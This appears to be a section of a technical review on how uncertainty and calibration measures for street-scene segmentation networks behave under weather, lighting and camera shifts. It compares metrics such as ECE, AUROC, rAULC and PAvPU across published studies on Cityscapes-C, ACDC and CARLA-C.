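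*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tests the shift between real and simulated street images. Networks are trained on either Cityscapes, which is real, or VIPER, which is simulated, and each is tested on the other dataset after the class labels are matched as well as possible. A change of camera is harder to isolate. The noise and compression in Cityscapes-C imitate parts of it, while ACDC and IDD change the camera along with many other things.

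### Can synthetic corruptions stand in for real weather?

Artificial fog takes little effort to produce, whereas real fog requires someone to drive through it and someone else to label the images. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether artificial corruptions are a good enough substitute for real ones. They evaluated many Cityscapes-trained networks on Cityscapes-C (synthetic) and ACDC (real), then correlated the networks' mean intersection-over-union (IoU) on the two datasets. They used the middle severity level because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

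| Synthetic corruption | Real images in ACDC | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average but not for every condition. The low correlation for night is unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. The fog result is stranger, because street images overlaid with pictures of frost predicted performance in real fog much better than images with artificial fog did. Perhaps these correlations mainly reflect a network's general robustness rather than how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

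Even the average correlation has limited use here. It shows that networks that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, which helps in choosing between networks, but it could be perfect even if every network made twice as many errors in real weather as in synthetic weather. The study also measured segmentation accuracy rather than calibration, so it does not show whether a network that is well calibrated on synthetic fog is well calibrated on real fog.

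*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models, also reports that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy. But it comes from the same research group and measures accuracy rather than calibration, so it adds little independent evidence about calibration. Until someone runs that comparison, calibration results on Cityscapes-C are best read as evidence only about similar corruptions.

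### Measures for probabilities

The choice of measure depends partly on whether the score is a probability. It depends just as much on whether the measure is sensitive to a change in the general level of uncertainty, which a global shift often causes. In the table, the measures that rank pixels use only the shifted images, while shift detection compares those images with familiar ones.

| Measure | Needs probabilities | Changes if uncertainty rises equally on every pixel of the shifted images |
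|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error, Brier score | yes | yes |
| AUROC for wrong pixels | no | no |
| Prediction rejection ratio, relative area under the lift curve | no | no |
| Patch measures with a frozen threshold | no | yes |
| Image-level shift detection | no | yes |

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), sort the $N$ pixels into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $m$ with $n_m$ pixels, compare the average confidence with the share of correct labels:

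$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 pixels are correct with confidence 0.99 and 40 are wrong with confidence 0.98. If they all fall into one bin, the average confidence is 0.986 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.386. If a bin boundary separates the two groups, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.98 = 0.398$. Binning can matter more in other cases, so de Jorge and colleagues also tried bins with equal numbers of pixels and a version without bins. All three methods led to similar conclusions. They also found that 20,000 of the roughly two million pixels in each image are enough for a stable estimate.

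ECE weights each bin by its number of pixels, so common and easy surfaces dominate it. Suppose 99% of pixels lie in a bin with a gap of 0.001 and 1% in a bin with a gap of 0.5. The ECE is only 0.006, even if the second bin contains all the pedestrians. Kahl and colleagues instead use average calibration error, which weights all non-empty bins equally and would be 0.25 here. However, a few odd pixels in a nearly empty bin can then strongly affect the result.

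ECE also discards the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. A network that is 10 points too confident in fog gets the same ECE as one that is 10 points too cautious, although overconfidence leads to missed errors and excessive caution leads to false alarms. A report on global shifts should therefore also give average confidence and accuracy.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

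$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\big(p_{ic} - y_{ic}\big)^2$$

where $y_{ic}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is lowest when the network reports the true probabilities, so a network cannot improve its score by exaggerating. A simpler version uses only the confidence $p$, with a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ for a correct pixel and $p^2$ for a wrong one. The table uses this version.

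| Pixels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 correct at 0.99, 40 wrong at 0.98 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 1 |
| 60 correct and 40 wrong, all at 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 90 correct and 10 wrong, all at 0.90 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |

The last two networks are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ because one makes fewer errors. A higher Brier score in fog may therefore mean worse calibration, more errors or both. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) also describes the negative log-likelihood as a hybrid of performance and uncertainty quality.

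Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, raise a different objection to ECE. They argue that temperature scaling can make an ordinary network and a Bayesian one equally calibrated, so ECE cannot be used to tell which network's predictions are guesses. The objection is strongest on familiar images, where developers can choose the temperature. Under the frozen protocol, a temperature chosen on familiar images may not make the two networks equally calibrated in fog, so ECE may distinguish them there.

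Neither measure applies directly to densities, mutual information or total evidence, so Kahl and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits a curve such as $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$ to turn a score $s$ into a probability of being correct. To respect the protocol, researchers must fit $a$ and $b$ on familiar images. The ECE in fog then depends on both the score and the curve, so researchers cannot tell from a poor result which of them failed.

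### Measures of ranking

Postels and colleagues avoid the conversion by testing only how the uncertainty scores rank the pixels. Their AUROC, in the last column of the table above, is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified pixel has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one.

Other ranking measures imitate what a cautious system might do, which is to discard the least certain pixels and keep the rest. If the score is good, accuracy on the remaining pixels rises as the system discards more. The area under this curve favours networks that were more accurate to begin with. The prediction rejection ratio, as de Jorge and colleagues describe it, corrects for this by comparing the area $A$ with those for a random order and for an oracle that discards all the wrong pixels first:

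$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

An uncertainty score no better than chance gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1, or 100%. An uncertainty score that is lower on wrong pixels than on correct ones gets a negative value.

The relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), which Postels and colleagues introduced, starts from the most certain pixels. Let $F(q)$ be the accuracy on the fraction $q$ of pixels with the lowest uncertainty, and let $F_R$ be the accuracy with a random order. Then

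$$\text{AULC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F(i/N)}{F_R} - 1, \qquad \text{rAULC} = \frac{\text{AULC}}{\text{AULC}_{\text{optimal}}}$$

Suppose a model's predictions for four pixels, ordered from most to least certain, are correct, correct, wrong and correct. The accuracies on the first one, two, three and four pixels are 1, 1, 0.667 and 0.75, which average 0.854. A random order would average 0.75 and a perfect order 0.938, so the rAULC is $0.104/0.188 = 0.56$. The AUROC is 0.67 because the wrong prediction is less certain than two of the three correct ones.

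The prediction rejection ratio for these pixels is also 0.56. The two values match because $F_R$ is the overall accuracy, which cancels when we divide by the optimal value. Implementations can still differ, for example in whether they exclude discarded pixels from the calculation or count them as corrected.

When calculated only on foggy images, these measures would all stay the same if fog lowered every uncertainty score by the same amount. They also depend on which errors are common. Ambiguous object outlines tend to have high uncertainty, so a score that did little more than mark outlines could rank errors well in clear images if most errors were on outlines. The same score would have a lower AUROC in fog if the model mislabelled a large stretch of road away from any outline.

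### Pooling can hide a failure

Suppose a network gives every pixel a confidence of 0.80, but its accuracy is 0.90 in clear images and 0.70 in fog. With equal numbers of clear and foggy pixels, the pooled accuracy is 0.80 and the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Calculated separately, the ECE is 0.10 in each condition. The pooled ECE is 0 because the network's underconfidence in clear images cancels its overconfidence in fog.

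Pooling pixels across images can also make a ranking look better than it is within any one image. Suppose the score is 0.2 on all 100 clear pixels, of which 10 are wrong, and 0.4 on all 100 foggy pixels, of which 30 are wrong. The AUROC is 0.5 within each condition because every pixel there has the same score. It rises to 0.66 when the pixels are pooled, because wrong pixels more often come from the foggy image. The score can therefore help a vehicle decide when to slow down, but not where the road ends.

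Separate and pooled rankings therefore serve different practical purposes. Postels and colleagues pool all severities, including the clean images, to compare methods, and calculate scores separately at each severity to show how they change as the shift grows.

Expressing results relative to a baseline can also hide a failure, because an uncertainty method can still outperform the baseline when both have become unusable. Smith and Ferrie show most of their results relative to a plain network tested under the same conditions. Swapping Cityscapes and VIPER caused no more variation in these relative results than changing the data set or the architecture. But the absolute results for calibration and failure detection, which they also report, became much worse.

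### Fixed thresholds on patches

A system that brakes or hands over control needs a threshold. Mukhoti and Gal divide each image into small square patches. A patch is accurate if the share of correct pixels exceeds one threshold, and uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds another, such as the average over a validation set. Counting the accurate or inaccurate ($a$, $i$) and certain or uncertain ($c$, $u$) patches gives

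$$p(\text{accurate}\mid\text{certain}) = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_{ac}+n_{ic}}, \qquad p(\text{uncertain}\mid\text{inaccurate}) = \frac{n_{iu}}{n_{ic}+n_{iu}}$$

A third measure, PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty), is the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain.

These measures work for any score, and they depend on the score's absolute level when the threshold is fixed. A hypothetical example with 100 patches per image shows why the threshold has to stay fixed.

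| Image and threshold | $n_{ac}$ | $n_{ic}$ | $n_{au}$ | $n_{iu}$ | p(accurate given certain) | p(uncertain given inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, frozen | 85 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Fog, frozen | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Fog, median of the foggy image | 35 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

With the frozen threshold, three quarters of the inaccurate patches in fog count as certain. Resetting the threshold to the median of the foggy image makes half of all patches uncertain by construction. This raises the share of inaccurate patches marked as uncertain from 0.25 to 0.63, although the model and its scores do not change.

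*Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Ma, Rai and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is no generally accepted way to choose these thresholds and that patch size also matters. It criticises using one uncertainty threshold for all classes. Rare classes have much higher uncertainty than common ones, so a single threshold may mostly separate pedestrians from road instead of wrong patches from right ones. The paper recommends reporting each class separately.

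PAvPU also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is never uncertain scores 0.95 if 95% of its patches are accurate. The two conditional probabilities are more informative together, because a model can easily score well on just one. For example, a model that is uncertain everywhere flags every inaccurate patch but leaves no certain patches to use.

### Detecting a shifted image

To measure image-level shift detection, De Jorge and colleagues calculate the AUROC with which an image's average confidence separates Cityscapes images from shifted ones. This requires no segmentation labels. The AUROC shows whether the network's confidence could be used to flag unfamiliar scenes or help developers find images worth labelling.

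Smith and Ferrie test out-of-distribution detection on familiar street scenes with an unknown object added, so a good result is little evidence of how a model would handle fog.

Scoring a whole image also requires choosing how to combine its pixel uncertainties into a single number. Kahl and colleagues compared the sum over all pixels, the most uncertain patch, and the average over pixels above a threshold. For images with one object, they dropped the sum because it mostly followed the object's size. On one of their lung-scan shifts, the choice between the other two affected the results more than changing other parts of the method typically did.

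This measure's main weakness is that it ignores whether the labels are right. Among the networks that de Jorge and colleagues tested, those that segmented better tended to detect shifts worse, and ResNet-18, a small, older network, detected them best. One explanation is that networks that segment foggy images well should lose less confidence on them.

Kahl and colleagues relate an image's uncertainty score to its errors by measuring failure detection on whole images. They argue that a human reviewer is more likely to take over an image than a single pixel. They discard the most uncertain images first and plot the average segmentation error of the rest, separately for familiar and shifted images. The area under this curve also depends on segmentation quality, so they subtract the smallest area that any ordering of the images could achieve.

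### No label shows the true epistemic uncertainty

All these tests are indirect because an annotator can label a pixel as road but can't label how much a particular network knows about it. Sicking and colleagues point out that explicit uncertainty labels are rarely available, so researchers usually have to judge a score against the model's predictions. Repeated training can supply a reference distribution, as described earlier, but that distribution shows how much the networks vary, not whether they are right.

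Kahl and colleagues could not say where epistemic uncertainty should appear in their artificial images, even though they fully controlled the data. Their network learned to outline spheres of one brightness and was then tested on cubes and on spheres of other brightnesses. Uncertainty should appear on the cubes if the network had learned to recognise shape, but on the differently shaded spheres if it had learned brightness. The training images fit either rule, so nobody knew which one the network had learned.

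The VALUES framework replaces the missing pixel label with a label for the whole image. The researchers create a shift on purpose, so they know which images are unfamiliar, and then check whether the epistemic score is higher on those images. They do not judge the uncertainty maps by eye, because they do not know what a correct map would look like. They also require tests of practical uses, including calibration and failure detection, because a score can pass the shift test and still not be useful. They criticise several earlier studies, including Mukhoti and Gal's, for evaluating epistemic uncertainty without any shift.

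A shift label is only a proxy for missing knowledge. For the lung scans, Kahl and colleagues tried six possible shifts and kept the two that reduced segmentation quality the most. The change from solid to non-solid nodules lowered the Dice score, a measure of overlap, from 0.81 to 0.61, while others lowered it by only 3 to 6%. They took the large drop as confirmation that the shift induces epistemic uncertainty. This is sensible, but the model also made more errors on the unfamiliar scans, so the test cannot show what an uncertainty score should do when a scan is unfamiliar but segmented well, or familiar but segmented badly.

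### Should uncertainty follow distance or error?

Researchers who build distance-aware networks want epistemic uncertainty to rise as an input moves away from the training data. Postels and colleagues also require it to follow the model's performance under a shift. An uncertainty score can do both only when the shift lowers performance.

The contrast shift in the IBN-Net-b experiment described earlier was harmless, since increasing the contrast by half left the error rate at 23.64%. Suppose a score separates wrong pixels from correct ones perfectly, with 0.3 for wrong pixels and 0.1 for correct ones, and that high contrast either leaves the score unchanged or adds 0.5 to it at every pixel.

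| Effect of high contrast on the score | AUROC for shifted images | Pooled AUROC for wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rises by 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Researchers measuring shift detection would prefer the score that rises, while those measuring error ranking would prefer the one that does not. The two measures have different targets, so this disagreement does not show a defect in either.

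The argument for basing uncertainty on distance from the training data is that nobody knows in advance whether a shift is harmless. Without labels from high-contrast images, high uncertainty on them seems justified, and good accuracy may look like luck. Mukhoti and Gal require a model to be accurate when it is confident, but they accept that it may also be accurate when it is uncertain, for instance on a class that was rare in training.

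If a network labels thousands of shifted images about as accurately as familiar ones, luck is unlikely to explain its accuracy. Its training was sufficient for labeling those images, even if they looked unusual, so high uncertainty would be a false alarm. A driver who gets false alarms whenever the light is unusual will soon ignore them.

Error is also an imperfect target, because many errors are aleatoric. A purely epistemic score should stay low on a blurred kerb that no amount of training data would clarify, but if the model mislabels those pixels, the low score reduces the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels. In line with this, Kahl and colleagues found that total uncertainty, rather than its epistemic part, was consistently best for calibration.

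Sicking and colleagues suggest starting with the application's requirements. A developer choosing images to label may want to find unfamiliar ones, including some that turn out to be harmless. A score used to judge whether a vehicle's outline of the road is reliable should rise with the likelihood of error, whatever the source. One could test the epistemic part more directly with the paired images in Cityscapes-C, looking only at pixels that the network labelled correctly before the corruption. If the score measures missing knowledge that affects accuracy, it should rise more on the pixels that become wrong than on those that stay right. Strong blur and noise also destroy information, so the test would work best with corruptions mild enough that a person could still label the scene.

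## How do uncertainty estimates behave when weather, light or camera changes?

Researchers had judged single-pass methods mainly by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, often on toy problems or small photographs. Postels and colleagues say they were the first to test whether these methods' uncertainty scores still follow a model's errors as the images gradually change. Their experiments measure only how well the scores rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, so they cannot show whether a network is overconfident overall.

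The first experiment used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on corrupted copies of its images, with 15 types of corruption at five levels each. The softmax entropy of an ordinary network separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.782. Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.866, ensembles 0.850 and SNGP 0.833. MIR scored 0.790, about the same as the ordinary network, and DDU scored much lower, at 0.673.

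A method that is good at detecting unfamiliar photographs can be worse at detecting wrong predictions on corrupted ones. DCU, which fits Gaussians to features trained to tell individual images apart, separated CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones with an AUROC of 0.921, against 0.820 for dropout. On corrupted photographs, its AUROC for detecting wrong predictions was 0.794, against 0.866 for dropout.

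### Simulated dusk and rain

For segmentation, Postels and colleagues used DRN-A-50, which has the residual layers that spectral normalisation requires. They compared six methods on Cityscapes-C and on their own simulated data, CARLA-C, where the sun sinks or the rain grows heavier. The training images came from 128 simulated drives of 500 frames each. For the shifted images, the simulated car repeated those routes past the same objects, so only the light or the weather differed.

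The table pools all levels of each shift, including the unchanged images. Both measures are about wrong pixels, and higher values are better.

| Method | Cityscapes-C: AUROC | Cityscapes-C: rAULC | CARLA-C: AUROC | CARLA-C: rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
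| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

On CARLA-C, DDU identifies wrong pixels slightly worse than chance. Given one wrong pixel and one correct pixel picked at random, it gives the wrong one the higher uncertainty 47% of the time, compared with 85% for softmax entropy. Its negative rAULC means that keeping the pixels with the lowest uncertainty gave slightly lower accuracy, on average, than keeping pixels at random.

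SNGP outperforms softmax entropy on the corrupted photographs and on Cityscapes-C. Postels and colleagues write that it does so consistently, but on CARLA-C SNGP is marginally lower on both measures. A difference of 0.001 in AUROC is too small to favour either method, especially with so few training runs (five per method according to the main text, but three for segmentation according to the appendix).

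The advantage of sampling methods is also less general than the paper suggests. Dropout is the best method on Cityscapes-C, but on CARLA-C it has a lower AUROC and rAULC than softmax entropy. Ensembles have the highest AUROC on CARLA-C but a slightly lower rAULC than softmax entropy.

Dropout falls much further behind on rAULC than on AUROC, perhaps because the two measures weight errors differently. The rAULC averages the accuracy of the most certain pixels over every possible cut-off, so an error near the top of the ranking lowers almost every term. A wrong pixel at fraction $r$ of the ranking, counted from the most certain, lowers rAULC by an amount roughly proportional to $\ln(1/r)$. This logarithm is 4.6 at the 1% mark and 0.69 in the middle, so the first error lowers rAULC nearly seven times as much as the second. For AUROC the ratio is only about two. Dropout probably made more errors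 among the pixels it was most certain about, and those errors matter most for safety.

The good performance of plain softmax entropy under a shift makes sense, because ambiguous borders produce errors in any light and entropy is high there. Postels and colleagues had expected it to do poorly because it measures aleatoric uncertainty. They scored dropout and ensembles by mutual information, which leaves out aleatoric uncertainty. Since the task was to find errors of every kind, a comparison using the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction would be fairer.

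These networks were also weak by current standards. On unchanged images, they reached a mean intersection-over-union of 0.50 to 0.53 on Cityscapes and 0.41 to 0.43 in the simulator, with images reduced to 400 by 640 pixels. A stronger network makes fewer errors in ordinary conditions, so a larger share of its errors under a shift would come from the shift. This might change the ranking of the methods.

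### Why did density scores do so badly?

Postels and colleagues conclude that developers who need well-calibrated uncertainty should avoid scores based purely on distance or density in feature space. One reason they give is that features contain much information irrelevant to whether the label is right. Their appendix adds a second argument, about the network's weights.

Let $z$ be a feature vector, $\theta$ the weights, and $q(\theta)$ a distribution over all the weights that fit the training data $X, Y$ reasonably well. The full density of feature vectors is

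$$p(z \mid X, Y) = \int_\theta \Big( \int_x p(z \mid x, \theta)\, p(x \mid X, Y)\, dx \Big)\, q(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The inner integral runs over inputs and the outer one over weights. DDU and MIR use a single trained network, so they compute only the inner integral. They account for which inputs are common, but not for the different features an equally good network might have produced. Postels and colleagues argue that this makes their uncertainty scores too low and poor at predicting errors.

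The table gives this argument only limited support. An ordinary softmax network also has a single set of weights, yet its entropy ranked errors on CARLA-C about as well as an ensemble's mutual information did, so ignoring weight uncertainty can't by itself cause a result like DDU's.

DDU and MIR both fit Gaussians to features, and their AUROCs on Cityscapes-C were almost equal, at 0.731 and 0.729. On CARLA-C, MIR's AUROC rose slightly to 0.744 while DDU's fell to 0.467. The methods differ in how they try to prevent feature collapse and in whether they use the best-fitting Gaussian or the total density. One of these differences, or something in the implementation, must have a large effect when the light changes. MIR was still clearly worse than softmax entropy, so the advice to avoid density scores holds for both methods, but it is too broad to say that density scores fail in realistic conditions.

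A density score can fall below chance if it makes both of the mistakes described earlier at once. For example, darkness might move sky features into the middle of the building cluster, so that the network mislabels the sky and the score gives it low uncertainty. Darkness might also move road features away from every cluster without changing their label, so that the score gives correctly labelled pixels high uncertainty. Postels and colleagues did not include DDU in their example images, so it is unclear whether this happened.

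### A dark sky labelled as a building

Softmax entropy performs well on average on CARLA-C, but it failed in the darkest scene that Postels and colleagues illustrate. With the sun five degrees below the horizon, all the pictured networks tended to label the whole sky as building. As described earlier, softmax entropy mainly marks outlines, and here it was high only near the borders of objects and low across most of the mislabelled sky. Dropout, SNGP and MIR assigned higher uncertainty to the sky.

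The pooled result can hide such a failure because it combines the darkest scenes with many milder ones. Only six of the 36 sun positions are at or below the horizon, so if each position contributed the same number of images, those six would make up a sixth of the sunset data. A developer would need a separate result for night, since a vehicle can spend hours in the dark.

Postels and colleagues' uncertainty maps illustrate poor ranking within an image, but they are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. Before drawing each map, the researchers cut off values more than two standard deviations from its mean, then rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. The maps can therefore show that the sky was less uncertain than the borders in the same image, but not how high the uncertainty was, whether it rose after sunset, or how one method's level compared with another's.

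The training procedure also makes this test slightly easier, because it randomly varied the brightness and contrast of the training images by up to about 20%. This exposed the networks to mild changes in light but did not prepare them for a black sky.

### Calibration on real adverse-weather images

De Jorge and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on real photographs, which the ranking results do not do. The newer networks they tested include several transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design was influenced by transformers. The older networks all build on ResNet.

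De Jorge and colleagues calculated the fortyfold growth in calibration error, mentioned at the start, by dividing every network's error by the lowest error that any network had on Cityscapes. If that lowest error is half a percentage point, an error of 20 points on ACDC counts as a fortyfold increase, even for a network whose own Cityscapes error was much higher. The twofold and threefold increases in segmentation error use the same kind of common baseline.

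An appendix gives absolute values for a few networks. The figures in this table are in per cent or percentage points. IDD is the set of Indian street scenes.

| Network | Mean IoU: Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC | ECE: Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 76.4 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 0.67 | 5.18 | 19.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.4 | 64.1 | 58.8 | 0.77 | 5.53 | 18.95 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.14 | 18.59 |
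| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.46 | 21.37 |

Calibration error grew between 11-fold and 29-fold from Cityscapes to ACDC, depending on the network. SegFormer's error grew by the smallest factor but ended up the largest, because SegFormer was the worst calibrated to begin with, so the absolute values are more useful than the ratios. In adverse weather, all four networks had a gap of roughly 20 points between confidence and accuracy.

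Segmenter and ResNet-50 segment Cityscapes almost equally well. On ACDC, which includes bad weather, Segmenter's segmentation score is nearly 16 points higher, but its calibration error is less than one point lower, so its probabilities are almost as misleading as ResNet-50's.

Segmenter is slightly more accurate on ACDC than on the Indian scenes, as measured by mean intersection-over-union, but its calibration error is more than four times as high on ACDC. This may be partly because mean intersection-over-union weights every class equally, while calibration error weights every pixel equally. A network that recognises people and signs but mislabels a large dark sky could do reasonably well on the first measure and badly on the second.

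Calibration in clear weather poorly predicted calibration in bad weather. When SegFormer trained for half as many steps, its calibration error on Cityscapes dropped from 1.93 to 1.07, but its error on ACDC stayed at about 21.3. Pretraining ConvNeXt on a much larger set of photographs raised its error on ACDC slightly, from 18.95 to 20.07. Across all the networks, de Jorge and colleagues found no clear relationship between segmentation quality and calibration error on any of the three data sets.

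Calibration error has no sign, so these numbers alone do not prove overconfidence. The fixes covered in a later section lowered the networks' confidence on shifted images and reduced the error, which suggests that confidence was mostly too high. The results combine fog, rain, snow and night, so they cannot show which condition harmed calibration most.

### Better ranking without better calibration

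The same networks compare differently on how well their confidence ranks their errors, which De Jorge and colleagues measured with the prediction rejection ratio. The older ResNet networks ranked their errors best on Cityscapes, but the newer networks did better on ACDC, where they also segmented better. Among the ResNet networks, those with better segmentation on ACDC were worse at ranking their errors there.

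In bad weather, a newer network's confidence can differ from its accuracy by about 20 points and still be a better guide to which pixels are wrong. This helps a system that sends its least certain pixels for a second check, but not one with a fixed rule such as "brake if confidence is below 80%", because 80% confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy as in clear weather.

Mask2Former, which segmented all three data sets best, has the opposite pattern. Its calibration on Cityscapes was poor, but its calibration error grew less than the other networks' as the shift became stronger. Its ranking, which is used to find errors, was significantly better than theirs on Cityscapes but significantly worse on ACDC.

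This counter-example matters for Prior2Former, which builds on Mask2Former. A mask network that detects anomalies well may still fail to score wrong pixels as more uncertain than correct ones in fog. But Prior2Former computes and trains its masks differently, so Mask2Former's results may not apply to it. A direct test would run both networks on ACDC and compare their scores on wrong and correct pixels in each type of weather.

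### Artificial fog and rain on the same streets

ACDC differs from Cityscapes in place and camera as well as weather, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of weather. Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025) avoided this problem in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* by adding artificial fog and rain, each at three strengths, to Cityscapes images, which keeps the streets, camera and labels the same. However, the correlations described earlier suggest that artificial fog can be a poor substitute for real fog.

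One study compared an ordinary supervised network with UniMatchV2, a semi-supervised method that also learns from unlabelled images. UniMatchV2 uses the network's predictions on a lightly altered image as labels for heavily altered copies, which trains the network to give the same answer despite changes in appearance. Both networks had labels for one eighth of the Cityscapes training images and no further training on fog or rain.

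Segmentation got worse as fog and rain grew stronger, though UniMatchV2 degraded less than the supervised network. In fog, calibration error rose while the ranking measures barely changed, which is possible because ranking and calibration can change separately. In rain, calibration error stayed fairly stable and the ranking measures improved, particularly for UniMatchV2.

The ranking measures here were Mukhoti and Gal's two conditional probabilities, with the threshold set to each image's median uncertainty, so half the pixels in every image were marked uncertain. The finding that uncertainty quality barely changed in fog therefore describes how pixels rank within an image, and results could be very different in a vehicle that uses a fixed threshold.

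UniMatchV2 was also worse than the supervised network at flagging errors. Under fog and rain, it marked just over 60% of its wrong pixels as uncertain, while the supervised network marked about 85%. In one foggy image, both networks mislabelled a region on the left as building, but only the supervised network marked it as uncertain. Training a network to ignore changes in appearance could cause this gap, but the gap already existed in clear weather, where the figures were 58.6% and 83.5%.

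A simple check raises a question about what this gap measures. If half of all pixels are certain and a share $e$ of all pixels is wrong, then

$$p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain}) = 1 - 2e\,\big(1 - p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate})\big)$$

For UniMatchV2 in clear weather, Landgraf and colleagues report 0.873 and 0.586 for the two probabilities, which implies that about 15% of pixels are misclassified. The supervised network's values of 0.942 and 0.835 imply about 18%. Both error rates are surprisingly high for networks with a mean intersection-over-union of 0.84 and 0.83. This may be because the calculation counted unlabelled pixels as errors, or because the values are averages over images, which would make the formula only approximate.

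If unlabelled pixels were included, part of the gap would come from regions outside the known classes rather than from mistakes about roads or cars. This fits the paper's clear-weather example, in which UniMatchV2 confidently predicted several people in an unlabelled region, while the supervised network made a noisy prediction with high uncertainty.

Landgraf and colleagues combine accuracy, calibration and the two conditional probabilities into a single number, the Reliable Segmentation Score. With equal weights it is

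$$\text{RSS} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{\text{mIoU}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{ECE}} + \dfrac{1}{p(\text{acc} \mid \text{cer})} + \dfrac{1}{p(\text{unc} \mid \text{inacc})}}$$

The score is a harmonic mean, chosen because it penalises a low value in any part, but a severe loss of calibration may lower it only slightly. UniMatchV2 scores 0.790 in clear weather, with a calibration error of 0.022. If that error rose to 0.20, about the level that de Jorge and colleagues found on ACDC, and nothing else changed, the score would drop only to 0.756. If ranking also improved modestly, with the share of flagged errors rising from 0.586 to 0.65, the score would recover to 0.781.

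In fog and rain, the score fell less for UniMatchV2 than for the supervised network. Landgraf and colleagues attribute this to better uncertainty estimates despite the loss of accuracy, but still consider UniMatchV2 significantly less reliable because it leaves so many errors unflagged. Here, the separate measures are more informative than the combined score.

### Mixtures of experts on unfamiliar roads

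Pavlitska and colleagues tested whether the mixture of experts described earlier handles unfamiliar images better than an ensemble. They trained one expert on city streets and the other on motorways, using A2D2, a German driving data set. The unfamiliar images were 1,421 "ambiguous" scenes from the same data set, showing kinds of road absent from training. The ensemble averaged the same two experts, so it differs from a deep ensemble, in which every network trains on the same data.

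On the ambiguous scenes, the mixtures were better calibrated than the ensemble and the dropout network on every measure except maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any one confidence bin. This advantage was most consistent when uncertainty was measured by predictive entropy, the entropy of the final prediction, and less so with mutual information.

The result changed when Pavlitska and colleagues applied 19 artificial corruptions to the familiar scenes. With predictive entropy, the ensemble often had the lower calibration error and Brier score. One possible cause is the way the two methods combine disagreeing experts. For expert probabilities $p_e$ and gate weights $w_e$, the mixture predicts

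$$p_{\text{mix}}(c \mid x) = \sum_e w_e(x)\, p_e(c \mid x)$$

Suppose one expert gives road a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and the gate puts 90% of its weight on the first. The mixture then gives road a probability of 0.82, while the ensemble gives it 0.5. The mixture's answer is better if the gate has favoured the right expert, but if corruption has made it favour the wrong one, the mixture is confidently wrong while the ensemble is undecided. As noted earlier, the spread of the gate's weights is a poor indicator of unfamiliar images. Pavlitska and colleagues did not test this explanation.

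They report that the mixtures were better at identifying errors in corrupted images, but this depends heavily on the score used. The table gives, as a percentage, the area under the PAvPU curve, which averages patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty over many thresholds.

| Uncertainty score | Dropout network | Ensemble | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 87.56 | 79.50 | 78.95 |
| Mutual information | 84.80 | 78.00 | 93.18 |

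The mixture ranks last of the three with one score and first with the other. The dropout network also shows that the area can be high even when most errors go unflagged. With mutual information, it flagged at most 14.4% of its errors at any threshold and still had an area of 84.80, presumably because most patches were accurate and certain. It may have flagged so few errors because two runs with a dropout rate of 0.1 produced almost identical predictions.

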